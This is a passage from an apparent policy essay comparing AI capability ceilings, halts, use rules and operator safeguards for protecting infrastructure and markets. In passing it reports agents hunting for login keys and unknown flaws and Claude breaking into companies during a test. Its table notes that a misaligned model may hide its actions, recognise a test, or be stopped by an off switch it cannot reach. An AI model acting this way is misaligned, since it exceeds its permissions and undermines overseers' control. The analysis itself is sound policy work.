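One item on the list is society's dependence on AI. The more hospitals, utilities and armies rely on it, the more disruptive restraint appears, and much the same is true of an emergency shutdown.

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and recommends acting early. The proposed first steps are modest: better tracking of chips, reporting requirements for developers, research on monitoring, and talks between the United States and China. They would help even governments that never want a halt, because slowing or steering development requires much the same tools.

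### A ceiling does not fix a faulty alarm

No ceiling on AI models would have prevented most of the failures that have harmed infrastructure and markets. The alarm software in Ohio and the old function at Knight Capital were not AI. A ceiling would have prevented the false report on the Chinese ship only if it had forbidden ordinary chatbots. Even a complete halt under Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing models, so the switching assistant with the outdated diagram would stay in the control room.

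A ceiling might even prolong such faults. Suppose today's assistant gives one wrong answer in 1,000 and its successor would give one in 10,000. At 5,000 questions a day, the ceiling would mean five wrong answers a day instead of one every two days.

Supporters of a ceiling can reply that fewer errors do not necessarily mean less harm. Suppose the old assistant made five errors a day and utilities caught 95% of them, so that one got through every four days. If utilities come to trust the better assistant and stop checking its answers, its one error every two days gets through, which is twice as many. Capability also affects how far a malfunction can go. Knight's software could only place orders, while OpenAI's agents looked for login keys and unknown flaws. A ceiling mainly limits the worst case, and its supporters could not honestly promise fewer everyday faults.

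### Benefits, rivals and armed forces

Anderljung and Hazell (2023) point out in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that restricting a model's capability can reduce useful work more than harmful work. They accept targeted restrictions if the potential harm is high and other measures are insufficient. Their paper deals only with deliberate misuse, but the same test seems reasonable for malfunctions. By that test, a general ceiling on model capabilities is a poor way to protect an alarm system, because the utility can protect it itself. It is a better way to guard against agents that nobody can contain.

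Delay can also harm individuals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. One reply is that existing models would remain available under a ceiling or a halt, so society would lose future benefits but keep present ones. That reply is stronger for control rooms, where useful tools already exist, than for medicine, where the hoped-for cures may depend on better models.

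Amodei nevertheless rejects a halt, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. A ceiling that only American companies observed would work only until others caught up. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that voluntary pauses cannot change the race between states. They expect states to deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. This might restrain a government that ignores treaties, but it would also endanger infrastructure, because a data centre that trains a threatening model may also run software for hospitals. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI facilities far from cities, which would protect city residents but not customers elsewhere who rely on the data centres.

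Barnett proposes verification. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, and satellite images, electricity use and purchase records could reveal hidden chips without a visit. Computing power is also easier to inspect than the purpose of a program. Barnett concedes that military data centres are the hardest case, because a state may refuse to open them even if it has nothing to hide. The Decoder's *openai says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI's leaders have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development.

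Rules for developers can affect armed forces indirectly, because the Pentagon uses commercial models. If a developer's tests find a defect, military users can benefit too. An army that trains its own model would not have this protection. Trump's June memorandum also makes it harder for a supplier to repair or withdraw a model without the government's approval.

### Use rules, operator safeguards and model rules

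| Failure | Use rules | Operator safeguards | Model rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure malfunction | A ban keeps the fault away from sensitive work; conditions only make harm less likely | Usually the best protection, unless the safeguard relies on the same wrong data | Tests and shared reports can find repeated faults; a ceiling or halt leaves existing faults in place |
| Misalignment | A ban still works; the model may ignore a condition | Narrow permissions and an off switch the model cannot reach limit the damage, but operators may not notice a model that hides its actions | Audits, monitoring during training and ceilings address the source, though a model may recognise a test |
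| Agents outside their deployment | Rules at the target do nothing; a ban on hacking tests from connected machines can help | Secure logins and quick detection protect the target | Closed test environments, live monitoring and limits on hacking ability can stop the agent at its source, but not copies that people have already downloaded |

The categories overlap. For example, a ban on running hacking tests from connected machines both restricts a use and places a duty on a developer. Some columns have more evidence behind them than others, because engineers have decades of experience with relays, trading halts and backups, while Illinois's annual audits of developers will not begin until 2028.

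A utility that has money for only one kind of protection should start with its own safeguards, because they work against intruders and against faults in both AI and ordinary software. A government also has reason to act on models, because the companies that Claude broke into had not chosen to use it there, and the people running the test were best placed to stop it.
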